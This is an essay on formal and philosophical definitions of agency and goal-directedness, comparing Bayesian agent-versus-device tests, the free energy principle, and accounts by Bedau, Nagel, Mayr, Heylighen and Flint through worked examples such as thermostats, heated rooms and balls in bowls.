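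Dennett left the comparison between stances informal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns it into a calculation, which it introduces with three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is borderline because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to state. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is easier to describe by its goal. Its policy network can play well without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

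The calculation starts with two classes of hypothesis. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is an objective together with a policy that nearly always takes a best action for it. Each class predicts the system's behaviour by averaging over all its members, weighted by how plausible the observer thought each one beforehand. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the devices and the agents gave to what the system actually did, and the observer starts out undecided between the classes, Bayes' rule gives

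P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices could respond only to the type of cell in front of them and their own last move. With 24 such situations and four possible actions in each, there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Each agent had the goal of reaching one particular balloon and could make mistakes at any fixed rate. Each score in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability under the class, so lower is better.

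| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with probability 0.92 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypotheses than under the reactive rules. The slow path to the blue balloon was also classified as an agent's, because a simple reactive rule could not easily produce even a clumsy route there. Neither class described the random path well, since assigning equal probability to the four possible moves would have scored 138.6, better than both.

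A sixth path shows how much the classification depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. The triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. With agents that keep a single goal, the agent score was 92.14, against 64.49 for devices, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score for the same path dropped to 30.30. The wall-following triangle might also have scored differently if the list of goals had included staying away from walls.

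Widening the lists to include every computable hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. If only length counts, a device can contain an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter. The same problem arose with the rat's route-finder. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to run. But agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so now everything may look like an agent. Their remedy is to double the penalty for the length of each agent's objective. This is reasonable, but it is adjusted by hand to get sensible verdicts, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

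More data can't always replace that judgment. If each class contains a hypothesis that matches the behaviour perfectly, both classes soon predict equally well, and the verdict then depends on the weights the observer gave them at the start.

### What behaviour leaves open

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, showed that both classes can always contain a perfect match for deterministic behaviour. They consider a system that receives a sensor reading and produces an action at each time step, and an observer who knows its whole policy, including what it would have done with other readings. The observer imagines an environment for the system that returns sensor readings and sometimes registers a success, which the system can't detect. If no other policy would have a higher probability of at least one success there, the observer may describe the system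 as believing that it is in that environment and trying to succeed.

Every system has some interpretation like this, because all policies are equally good in an environment where success never happens, just as they are under a constant objective function. McGregor and colleagues therefore asked when a policy can be the only optimal one for some environment, and found that this is possible exactly when the policy is deterministic.

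A system that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, none of those policies can do better than the average, so each must do equally well. Each is therefore optimal too, and the mixture is not the only optimal policy.

In the other direction, any deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some environment. In this environment, sensor readings are random, and any reading can occur at any time. At each step, the system has a one-half probability of success if it has always acted as the policy prescribes. After a single departure, it can never succeed again. Following the policy therefore leads to success with probability 1. Any policy that might depart from it does worse, because there is always some chance that no success has occurred before the departure. This construction does the same job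 as the function that rewards whatever the system does, but it uses a belief about the world instead.

So nobody can identify agents by looking for behaviour that only an agent could produce. McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge to *Agents and Devices*. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), also questions whether anyone can in principle tell agents from non-agents. I don't think the theorem refutes the Bayesian method, though, because that method compares the simplicity of descriptions and doesn't require that only one exists. McGregor and colleagues list the lack of any way to rank attributions as a crucial gap in their framework, and they doubt that a belief such as "I must act exactly as I do or fail" would ever help to explain a real agent.

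An observer also can't separate a system's goals from its beliefs by its behaviour alone. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees can be described as aiming for 20 and believing that its thermometer is accurate, or as aiming for 22 and believing that its thermometer reads two degrees low. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so choosing between them requires independent evidence about the belief or the goal.

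The stance does place some constraints on what an observer attributes over time. Once an observer has attributed beliefs and a goal, an updated version of them will always fit the system's later behaviour. McGregor and colleagues have the observer update the beliefs on the sensor readings and also on the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. The assumption is needed because one success is enough. Suppose that after the first step the system can't tell whether it has succeeded. With probability 0.9 it has, and action A would bring a second success. With probability 0.1 it has not, and only action B would bring a first. B is the best choice despite the odds, because a second success adds nothing.

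The link with determinism depends on unlimited memory. Suppose a driver's home is at the second of two identical exits, and the driver can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off fails, and so does never turning off, but tossing a coin at each exit gets the driver home a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this old puzzle, and suspect that limits of this kind may eventually help to separate good attributions from empty ones.

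### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the observer's choices can't be eliminated. They start from an account of agency in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior commitment, and they call the commitments together a reference frame.

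Abel and colleagues begin their argument about goals with the triviality objection. A broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock fits the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock". Having a goal in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish one system from another, so what matters is whether the goal is meaningful. Behaviour alone can't settle that. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system could do. Researchers get an informative answer only by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, maximum entropy or Dennett's criterion of usefulness. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

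The last step is the weak one, because a verdict can depend on a principle without every principle being equally good. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles are defensible, but they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a candidate, which would make the choice far from arbitrary. They also don't formally define a frame or give a proof. In physics, velocity depends on a reference frame, but there are exact rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's. Agency has no such rules yet, so nobody can say which verdicts would stay the same in a different frame.

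The other commitments raise the same issue. Whether a fixed policy is adaptive depends on whether adaptation means any change of output in response to input or only a change in the policy itself. On the source of action, *Discovering Agents* proposes a test that doesn't rely on labels. A rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow through a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider, whereas an agent typically adapts when its actions have different effects. An experimenter can run this test and get a definite result. Abel and colleagues reply that the result still depends on which variables the experimenter put into the causal model. That is true, but two experimenters who agree on the variables must reach the same conclusion about the rock.

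### An objective that no system can miss

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, takes its objective from the system's own habits. Suppose that a system follows a smooth rule plus random fluctuations, and that in the long run it spends a stable proportion of its time in each region of its state space. Let p(x) be the resulting probability density. The *surprisal* of a state is −ln p(x), which is high for unusual states, so the corresponding objective is

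U(x) = ln p(x).

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, split the smooth part of the motion into a part that climbs U, a part that circulates along U's contours without changing it, and a correction term. The correction vanishes if the circulation has constant coefficients. Without the fluctuations and the correction, the system would never lower U.

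The unheated room is an easy case. Let it cool towards 10 degrees at rate r times the difference in temperature, while draughts add fluctuations with variance 2Γ per unit of time. Its temperature then has a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance Γ/r, so

U = −(r/2Γ)(T − 10)² + a constant.

This is V, the objective that the room raised as it cooled, in different units. Draughts can lower it at any moment. Including them, the expected rate of change of U is r²(T − 10)²/Γ − r, which is negative whenever the room is within one standard deviation of 10 degrees. The room therefore fails the average reading near 10 degrees, but 10 degrees is still its goal, because the objective is derived from the room's usual temperatures. If someone connects a heater, p moves to the new usual temperatures and the objective moves with it. If the heater breaks, the objective moves back, and the broken thermostat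 counts as pursuing 10 degrees just as the working one counted as pursuing 20.

Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the free energy principle is "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which nobody can use to throw a ball without details of the particular case. In their view, falsifiable claims come from specific models of specific systems. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) similarly treats the principle as consistent mathematics that observations can't refute.

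A system can still fall outside the principle's assumptions. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) lists several, including fluctuations of a particular kind and a boundary whose state, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. It also notes that no organism is truly in a steady state, because all organisms age and die. Anyone who applies the principle to an animal must therefore choose a period over which to measure p. The animal's usual states are those of a living body if the period is an afternoon, but not if it is a thousand years.

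Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that the free energy principle's appeal depends on conflating two claims. The descriptive claim is that any self-organising system that persists can be described as avoiding states that are improbable for it. This is plausibly true, but has no important consequences for how brains work. The explanatory claim is that systems persist by minimising *free energy*, a quantity that is never less than surprisal and is easier to compute because it uses a guess about the causes of sensory input. This claim would have consequences for how brains work, but a system could exist without minimising free energy. A commenter on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* similarly argues that a principle that applies to everything can't imply that bacteria learn about their surroundings, since an organism in a perfectly uniform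 environment might not need to.

A system could fail to meet its objective if p were taken from elsewhere, for instance from healthy members of the same species. A feverish animal would then fall short of its objective. But the objective would no longer follow from the animal's existence alone, and somebody would have to justify the choice of comparison group.

Some defenders of the principle accept that it covers cooling cups of tea, and distinguish kinds of goal-directedness by how far into the future a system's model extends. The tea's next temperature depends only on its present temperature and the room's, so it can be described without expectations about the future. Someone who adds cold milk to avoid burning their tongue is comparing the outcomes of possible actions. Such a person minimises *expected free energy*, which is the expected cost of a course of action minus the information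 it is expected to yield. A cautious sip may be worthwhile for the information alone. On this scheme, evolution is in the same category as the cooling tea, because selection acts on the organisms that exist now and does not compare imagined futures.

This grading separates cases that the bare principle groups together, but it depends on which model the system has. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), the technical source for the distinction, says that agents of the more advanced kind "(look as if they)" hold beliefs about their own behaviour. If the model is only an observer's interpretation of the system's behaviour, McGregor and colleagues' result applies, and a system with a short-sighted model under one description may have a far-sighted one under another. Unlike their framework, the free energy principle concerns a system's internal states as well as its outward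 behaviour. An observer could look for internal states that vary with the predicted outcomes of actions the system never takes, and a cup of tea has no such states.

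## Why would a thermostat count as goal-directed and a ball rolling to rest not?

Bedau takes it as obvious that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and a pendulum returning to rest is not, and asks what could justify these judgements. The usual answer appeals to two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines without mentioning goals. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course for the outcome.

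The woodpecker has both features, since it can start its search anywhere in the wood and tries another tree if one has no grubs. A thermostat has both too, but so does a ball in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone flicks it. With friction, a ball in a shallow bowl follows nearly the same rule as the weight on a spring, so it has an attractor and an objective that rises until the ball stops. Bedau calls the task of excluding such systems the *equilibrium problem*.

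Excluding everything that tends towards an equilibrium would rule out some systems that nearly everyone would say have goals. Bedau's example is the water in a mammal's blood, which the kidneys remove and the muscles release in amounts that keep it at about 90%. Requiring equifinality, meaning that different starts lead to the same end, doesn't help either, because a pendulum slowing to rest also has this property. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought that equifinality distinguished organisms from physical devices.

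Most philosophers have looked for a further condition on the system itself, rather than on people's interest in where it ends up. Bedau points out that if goals depended on that interest, undiscovered organisms would have none, and somebody could give a marble a goal just by caring whether it returned to the bottom of its bowl.

### Compensation that could have failed

Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensatory change. It is easy to imagine a room going cold and the thermostat leaving the heater off. It is harder to imagine a ball being moved up the side of a bowl without a force pulling it back, because gravity and the slope supply that force wherever the ball is.

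Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) used a relation called *directive correlation* to describe compensation. Let c be an earlier event that could have happened in several ways, and let C be the set of those ways. The event affects both the circumstances, e(c), and the system's response to them, r(c). Suppose that different values of c produce different circumstances and different responses. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances, with respect to a goal G, if for all c and c′ in C

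e(c) together with r(c′) leads to G if and only if c = c′.

In the heated room, let c be either a draught that cools the room to 12 degrees or a crowd of guests who warm it to 26. The goal is for the room to be between 18 and 22 degrees two steps later. The thermostat responds differently in each case, and each response achieves the goal in its own case but would fail in the other.

| Temperature after the event | Two steps later, heater on | Two steps later, heater off |
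|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18.48 | 11.28 |
| 26 | 27.44 | 20.24 |

The thermostat turns the heater on in the cold room and off in the hot one, and only those pairings of room and heater setting reach the goal. A woodpecker must likewise match its peck to the grub's position, because a peck in the right place for one grub misses another.

The definition requires that the mismatched combinations be possible. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, following Sommerhoff, made this a separate condition. Within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. For two variables E and R with ranges A and B, this means that

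for every a in A and every b in B, the system could have E = a and R = b at the same moment.

All four combinations in the table are physically possible, since the heater could be on or off at either temperature. For a ball in a shallow bowl, let x be its displacement from the bottom and F the force along the slope, which is roughly −kx for some positive k. The possible pairs (x, F) all lie on one line, so when the ball is to the right of the bottom, the force never pushes it further right. The ball therefore fails Nagel's condition, as he intended.

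But a working thermostat never produces the mismatched combinations either. Bedau argues that in any goal-directed system that works properly, the restoring forces match the deflecting forces, so the two can't be independent. Nagel answered that one should set aside any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a spinning device whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. Once the governor is detached from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, because no law of nature connects them. A thermostat passes this revised test because its heater can be disconnected.

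Bedau replies that someone can also dismantle the bowl. If they shatter it or slice off its sides, moving the marble no longer produces a matching force, because that connection depended on the bowl's shape as well as gravity. Both systems can also be reversed, so a defender of Nagel couldn't use reversal to distinguish them. Someone can rewire a thermostat to heat a room that is already warm, or turn a bowl upside down so that a marble to the right of the top rolls further right.

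Requiring other variables to be independent works no better. Bedau describes a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. Temperature and gravity vary independently, but the pendulum still has no goal. If the condition requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

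A last possibility is that the ball doesn't count because the connection between disturbance and compensation is too simple or direct, but Bedau's examples make this doubtful. In one, a pendulum hangs from another pendulum in a chamber without gravity, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. Its rubber band lengthens and shortens with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The machine is still just a pendulum, despite these very indirect connections.

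### Physical law or a program

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr instead classified processes by whether a program built into the system controls them. He called a process *teleonomic* if one does, as in a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched, and *teleomatic* if it reaches its end through physical laws alone. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives his teleomatic examples of a falling rock and a cooling piece of hot iron.

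Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Mayr was thinking mainly of a genetic program, which contains instructions for the process and so encodes its end point. Because the program exists before the process starts, nothing in the future has to act on the present. In animals that learn, the program is "open", meaning that experience can modify it. Mayr thought negative feedback improved precision but was not the essence of goal-directedness, and so he disagreed with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow.

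Under this distinction, the ball is teleomatic and the woodpecker is teleonomic, but the thermostat is harder to classify. Mayr meant to count programmed machines as teleonomic, and a dial set to 20 degrees looks something like a stored instruction. But the metal strip inside a traditional thermostat bends with temperature by physical law, just as hot iron cools. Nagel raised this problem with a clock, which Mayr wanted to include even though it works entirely automatically. Without a test for what counts as a program, it isn't clear why a dial's setting should be one and a bowl's curve should not, since the curve also exists beforehand and determines where the ball ends up.

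Nagel thought the distinction misclassified parts of animals as well. The knee reflex follows an inherited program, yet few people would call the kick goal-directed. His main objection was that people can recognise goal-directed behaviour without seeing any program. Okasha rightly finds this unconvincing, because how people recognise something need not be what makes it that thing. People recognised water, for example, long before they knew its chemical composition.

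For Okasha, the serious problem is biological. Which genes are active often depends on conditions outside the genome, so he doubts that the genome is a set of instructions that starts and controls a process. "Program" is at best a metaphor for what genes do. Allowing programs to be open doesn't help much, since the program is still supposed to initiate the behaviour. Okasha would keep Mayr's emphasis on internal causes but replace the program with an inner state that represents the goal. This leaves open whether a thermostat or a developing embryo has such a state.

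### Attractors that need a supply of energy

Heylighen's account identifies a goal with an attractor and does not require a program. Most of the traditional signs of goal-directedness follow from the definitions. Let A be an attractor and B its basin.

- Trajectories from any two states in B approach A, which is equifinality.
- If a perturbation moves the system to another state in B, the trajectory from there also approaches A, which is persistence.
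- The new trajectory generally passes through different states from the old one, so the system reaches the same end by another route, which is plasticity.

Heylighen also derives "concerted action", in which many parts of a system contribute to one result. When a state has many variables, approaching A means that they all change until their values form one of the combinations in A.

None of these steps excludes the ball. Heylighen, as quoted by Cool and colleagues, thought that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl doesn't show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". He therefore required the attractor to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium, meaning the system can stay there only while energy or matter flows through it.

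A ball at the bottom of a bowl needs no energy to stay there, whereas a woodpecker dies if it stops eating. A room at about 20 degrees on a 10-degree day loses an average of 2 degrees per step, which the heater must replace. If the heater is off, the room settles at 10 degrees, in equilibrium with the air outside. Heylighen's condition therefore counts the thermostat as goal-directed and excludes both the ball and the cooling room, a distinction the stepwise reading could not make.

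It still lets in too much. Suppose someone removes the thermostat and leaves the heater on permanently:

T′ = T − 0.2(T − 10) + 4.

The room now approaches 30 degrees from every starting temperature, and returns there if a draught cools it. Staying there requires constant heating. The room therefore has a far-from-equilibrium attractor whose basin is the whole state space, even though the heater has simply been left on. A change in the weather shows how this room differs from the one with a thermostat. If the outside temperature falls to 5 degrees, the constantly heated room settles at 25 instead of 30, while the thermostat-controlled room stays between 17 and 21.

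Convection cells, the circular currents that form in a liquid heated from below, are a similar case in nature. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an account of the Brussels research project that developed Heylighen's ideas, excludes them because they are too fragile. A small reduction in the temperature difference may destroy one. For CLEA, a goal-directed system must be *resilient*, meaning that it keeps reaching its goal despite a wide range of perturbations.

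The resilience requirement excludes the constantly heated room only if the perturbations include changes in the weather, which alter the dynamics rule. A test based only on basin size would rate that room very highly. CLEA also doesn't know how large a basin has to be for a system to count as resilient, so the requirement can rank systems by resilience but doesn't provide a cutoff.

*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* suggests another restriction: the direction of a goal-directed system must come, or appear to come, from the system itself, unlike that of a leaf blowing in the wind. The paper proposes circular causality, where a system's output feeds back into its input, as the source of this direction. But circular causality is too common to distinguish goal-directed systems from others. The constantly heated room has it too, because the warmer the room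 gets, the faster it loses heat, which slows its warming.

Cool and colleagues object that the energy condition also excludes too much. Their simulated creatures, in a system called Lenia, meet several of the traditional criteria. Yet Lenia's rules contain no variable for energy, so there is no equilibrium for the creatures to be far from. The computer's electricity supply, which a defender of Heylighen could point to, doesn't distinguish a living creature from a dead one, because the computer keeps using electricity after a creature has died and left a blank grid. The objection is particularly awkward for CLEA, whose model is meant to explain computer programs as well as organisms.

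Cool and colleagues would put the ball, their creatures and far-from-equilibrium systems on one continuum. A system's position on it would depend on features such as the number of dimensions of its attractor and the shape of its basin near the boundary. They don't yet have a way to measure this position, and leave open whether the geometry alone could provide one.

Other writers make the energy condition stricter. A self-organising process tends to undermine itself. A convection cell, for example, carries heat away from the hot side and so reduces the temperature difference that drives it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, look for the beginnings of purpose in linked processes that restrain this tendency in each other, each producing the conditions the other needs. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining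 organisation to preserve, recover or create the conditions it needs to remain viable.

Tying goals to self-maintenance excludes the constantly heated room, but it also excludes the thermostat, which keeps the room warm and does nothing to maintain itself. *A Matter of Time* accepts this, and contrasts organisms with machines whose designers assign their goals. But the goal of a machine's behaviour can differ from its designer's goal. Tugby notes that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer intended something else. A designer's intention is also already directed at a goal, so it can't explain what goals are.

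An account based on self-maintenance also has to explain an animal's individual goals. A woodpecker eats a grub and then goes off to do something else. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors in an animal's activity, connected by chains of means and ends to the maintenance of the whole. This fits the woodpecker better than a single permanent attractor, though it takes the account even further from thermostats.

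### An end that is good for something

Bedau thinks the difference lies in value rather than in physical conditions. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people in a room benefit from a working thermostat, but a ball rolling to rest need not benefit anything. He concludes that a tendency to reach an end can be goal-directed only if the end has some value. The value need not be for the system itself, so a thermostat can count even though it has no interests.

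To test this, Bedau adds value to a marble in a bowl without changing how the marble moves. In one example, a creature keeps its balance by keeping a marble-like object at the bottom of a bowl-like cavity in its organ of balance. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The marble rolls exactly as before, but it now has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the complexity of the creature or the people doesn't explain the difference, because a complicated solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and no goal would appear.

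If Bedau is right, no dynamics rule for the marble and bowl is enough to determine whether they belong to a goal-directed system. Two identical marbles could follow identical trajectories even though only one belonged to such a system. Enlarging the state space to include the creature would not show which of its states are good for it. In the general definition, Bedau's condition restricts the choice of objective function. The function must fit what the system does, and its high values must also correspond to something's good.

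The meaning of "good" is therefore crucial. Bedau says that X is good for Y only if X promotes Y's own interests, which don't depend on what anyone else wants from Y. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs a constant supply of it. Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices don't.

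This is a large gap, because a definition of goal-directedness should separate plants from vortices. One traditional theory explains a thing's good by its natural ends, but Bedau's theory explains ends by goods, so combining the two would be circular. Bedau answers that two concepts can clarify each other even if neither is more basic. That may be so, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether an unfamiliar system has a goal.

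The condition also has trouble with harmful goals. A moth that flies into a flame does itself no good. Bedau allows for ends that somebody wrongly believed or intended to be valuable, which covers a person who takes a useless medicine, but presumably not a moth. A defender could say that steering by light usually benefits moths. The condition would then apply to a type of behaviour in normal circumstances rather than to each occasion, and the defender would have to say which circumstances are normal.

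Value isn't sufficient for a goal either, and Bedau doesn't claim it is. If a loose marble rolls into a hole in a boat and stops a leak, the crew benefit, but only by luck. Something other than value must distinguish this marble from the one in the organ of balance.

### Accepting the ball

*Defining optimization* instead accepts that an attractor represents an optimiser, however simple the system, and treats agents as the more interesting class. It therefore doesn't need a condition that excludes the ball but includes the thermostat.

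Nagel thought that a concept covering nearly every process would be superfluous, but that doesn't follow if goal-directedness comes in degrees. Every object has a temperature, and the concept is still useful because objects differ in temperature. Bedau's objection is better. He argues that we would attribute the wrong goals to faulty systems, like the broken thermostat that counted as pursuing 10 degrees under the free energy principle. Measuring how strongly a faulty system pursues its goal would not help, because the fault has changed what the system tends towards.

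A definition that accepts attractors can still exclude some things that restrict a system's future. *Defining optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a small space when the water could otherwise have gone anywhere. Few people would call a cap an optimiser. The recovery reading also excludes it, because that reading requires the system to reach the target set from a much wider set of starting states, and a cap does not bring spilled water back into the bottle.

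Babcock and McShea have a theoretical reason to include the ball. In their *field theory*, a goal-directed entity moves under the direction of a larger physical structure, called a field, that surrounds it. A bacterium swims up a nutrient gradient that extends through the water. A billiard ball over a pocket falls in because of the Earth's gravity. Because the field covers a wide area, it can direct the entity from many starting points and redirect it after a disturbance. On this view, plasticity and persistence are therefore signs of goal-directedness rather than its definition.

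Babcock and McShea insist that the direction always comes from outside the system. A bacterium needs internal machinery to detect nutrients and swim, but nothing inside it contains information about where the nutrients are. It differs from a ball in having a kind of freedom. It alternates between straight runs and random tumbles, and the runs last longer when they happen to go up the nutrient gradient. The tumbles have causes inside the cell and don't depend on the nutrient field. A ball has no such independence, and leaves the path set by gravity only if something hits it or another field, such as a wind, acts on it.

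The thermostat fits this theory less easily than the ball does. The warmth of the surrounding air acts on the sensor, which looks like direction by a field. But turning the dial from 20 to 22 degrees changes the temperature the room settles at without first changing the air, so part of the direction seems to come from inside the thermostat. Babcock and McShea can answer that "external" is relative. Hormones are inside an animal but external to the organs they regulate, and a thermostat could similarly contain the field that directs its parts.

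That answer lets the thermostat count as goal-directed, but it also makes external direction very easy to find. The theory does exclude some influences, such as one billiard ball knocking into another of the same size. But Babcock and McShea also count an advertising campaign as a field in the literal sense. With fields this varied, the theory puts few limits on what can be goal-directed, and it has to rely on its account of freedom to distinguish a bacterium from a ball.

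*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* proposes a different way to rank such cases. Its starting point is a system that reduces its energy at every step, which it treats as entirely ordinary. Under its proposal, a system behaves more like an agent if it can go round an obstacle by moving away from its goal for a while. The ball may come to rest in a dent in the side of the bowl even though the bottom is lower, whereas a woodpecker that meets a fence can fly round it.

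If the objective is closeness to the food, an animal making a detour fails the stepwise reading, as the thermostat did. But the ability to make detours only distinguishes the animal from a ball, not the thermostat, because a simple thermostat responds only to the present error and can't let the room cool now in order to warm it more effectively later.

### Do goal-directed systems have anything in common?

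Mayr, Nagel and Bedau disagree about what makes a system goal-directed, but all three test their answers against cases they consider clear. Okasha questions whether those cases belong together. The traditional list includes a developing embryo, the regulation of body temperature, a foraging animal, a person writing an article and an engine. All of them tend to reach some end despite disturbances, but a biologist who finds out how a salamander regrows a limb learns nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream.

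Okasha also mentions psychological evidence that people see purposes where there are none from an early age. Perhaps a thermostat and a woodpecker remind people of someone deliberately pursuing a goal, and a ball in a bowl doesn't. The difference that philosophers have been trying to define would then lie partly in human reactions. There could still be real physical differences between the three systems, but the role of human reactions would explain why no physical condition has matched everyone's judgements.

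He judges that approaches like Nagel's have "arguably failed". None of them can exclude the marble while also picking out a single goal for each process and allowing for goals that a system never reaches. He thinks that either goal-directed systems share some internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal, or they don't form a natural kind.

Part of this argument depends on how much the definition is meant to cover. Okasha points out that people often give up or change their minds, so persistence is a poor guide to human purposes. This is a stronger objection to a theory meant to include people writing articles than to one meant only to distinguish a thermostat from a ball. For that narrower task, Heylighen's energy condition classifies both correctly, but the constantly heated room shows that the definition must also require stability when conditions change.

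Tugby responds to the same failures by exploring a third possibility, that goal-directedness is a real property which can't be reduced to patterns of behaviour. He argues that the obvious versions of the natural repair to Nagel's approach either have counterexamples or become empty. This repair considers what a system would do in other circumstances. Under it, a cat waiting at an empty mousehole is after a mouse because it would chase one if it appeared.

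He compares this with attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen if someone struck the object. Those attempts had similar problems, and in the 1990s many philosophers returned to the older idea that dispositions are basic properties of things. Goal-directedness might be a disposition of this kind. But a ball on a slope is disposed to roll down it, so the proposal still needs an account of which dispositions are goals. In his book on teleology, Tugby allows that even the water cycle and the rock cycle could be goal-directed systems.

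## What must the state space include?

A room with its heater left on looked as goal-directed as a room with a thermostat until the weather changed. A cold spell did not count as a perturbation, though, because the weather was part of the dynamics rule, not the state. Suppose each state instead includes both the inside and outside temperatures, and the outside temperature stays the same unless something disturbs it. Each room's target set contains every state whose inside temperature is within 4 degrees of the temperature that room usually has on a 10-degree day.

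| Room | Target set | Outside temperatures at which the room gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20 | 16 to 24 | −4 to 24 |
| Heater always on | 26 to 34 | 6 to 14 |
| No heater | 6 to 14 | 6 to 14 |

The two unregulated rooms settle at a fixed number of degrees above the outside temperature (20 with the heater on, 0 with it off), so a change of more than 4 degrees in the outside temperature moves them out of their target sets. The thermostat keeps its room in the target set over a 28-degree range of outside temperatures. In the old state space, every inside temperature was in the basin of all three rooms, so the thermostat had no advantage.

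Adding a variable can also weaken the case that a thermostat is goal-directed. If the state includes the dial setting, turning the dial from 20 to 25 is a perturbation, and the room does not return to 20 afterwards.

### Builders and bricks together

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposed a rule for what to include. The system must be a physically closed whole that contains both whatever does the optimising and whatever it works on. An *optimizing system* is one that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction B to a much smaller target set G, and still does so after perturbations. In symbols,

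The state space X must contain a set B and a much smaller set G inside B. From any state in B, repeatedly applying the dynamics rule f eventually brings the system into G and keeps it there.

This is the recovery reading with a set of states in place of a threshold on U.

One of Flint's examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, a power source, materials and a blueprint. B contains every arrangement of the chamber that has living builders and usable materials, and G contains those with a finished house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. If someone scrambles all the atoms in the chamber, no builders remain and the state is outside B. A state space that included only the bricks would show them arranging themselves into a house, and could not represent the loss of the builders.

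Another example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x, starting from 1. Its rule is

x′ = x − 0.004x(x² − 2).

If someone overwrites x with 5 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, since he allows any starting number. Starting at −1 leads to −1.414, and starting at 23 leads to about −25, then 40, and then ever larger numbers.

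Flint denies that colliding billiard balls are an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But the table's state includes every ball's velocity, and the states in which all the balls are still are a tiny part of the state space. Friction brings the table to one of those states whichever ball someone moves. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system even though cutting off a branch changes its final shape, so he should also count the balls. In a reply to a commenter, he accepted that the table qualifies in a sense, like a ball rolling down a hill.

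### Which part acts, and can it be redirected?

Optimizing systems differ in how far one can separate the part that acts from the part it acts on, which Flint calls *duality*. The division is clear when a robot moves a vase, but a tree has no such division. Its DNA can't be singled out as the part in charge, because every cell has a copy and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and nutrients that the whole tree collects. Flint thinks the question of which part of a system is the optimizer often has no answer, just as nobody can say whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

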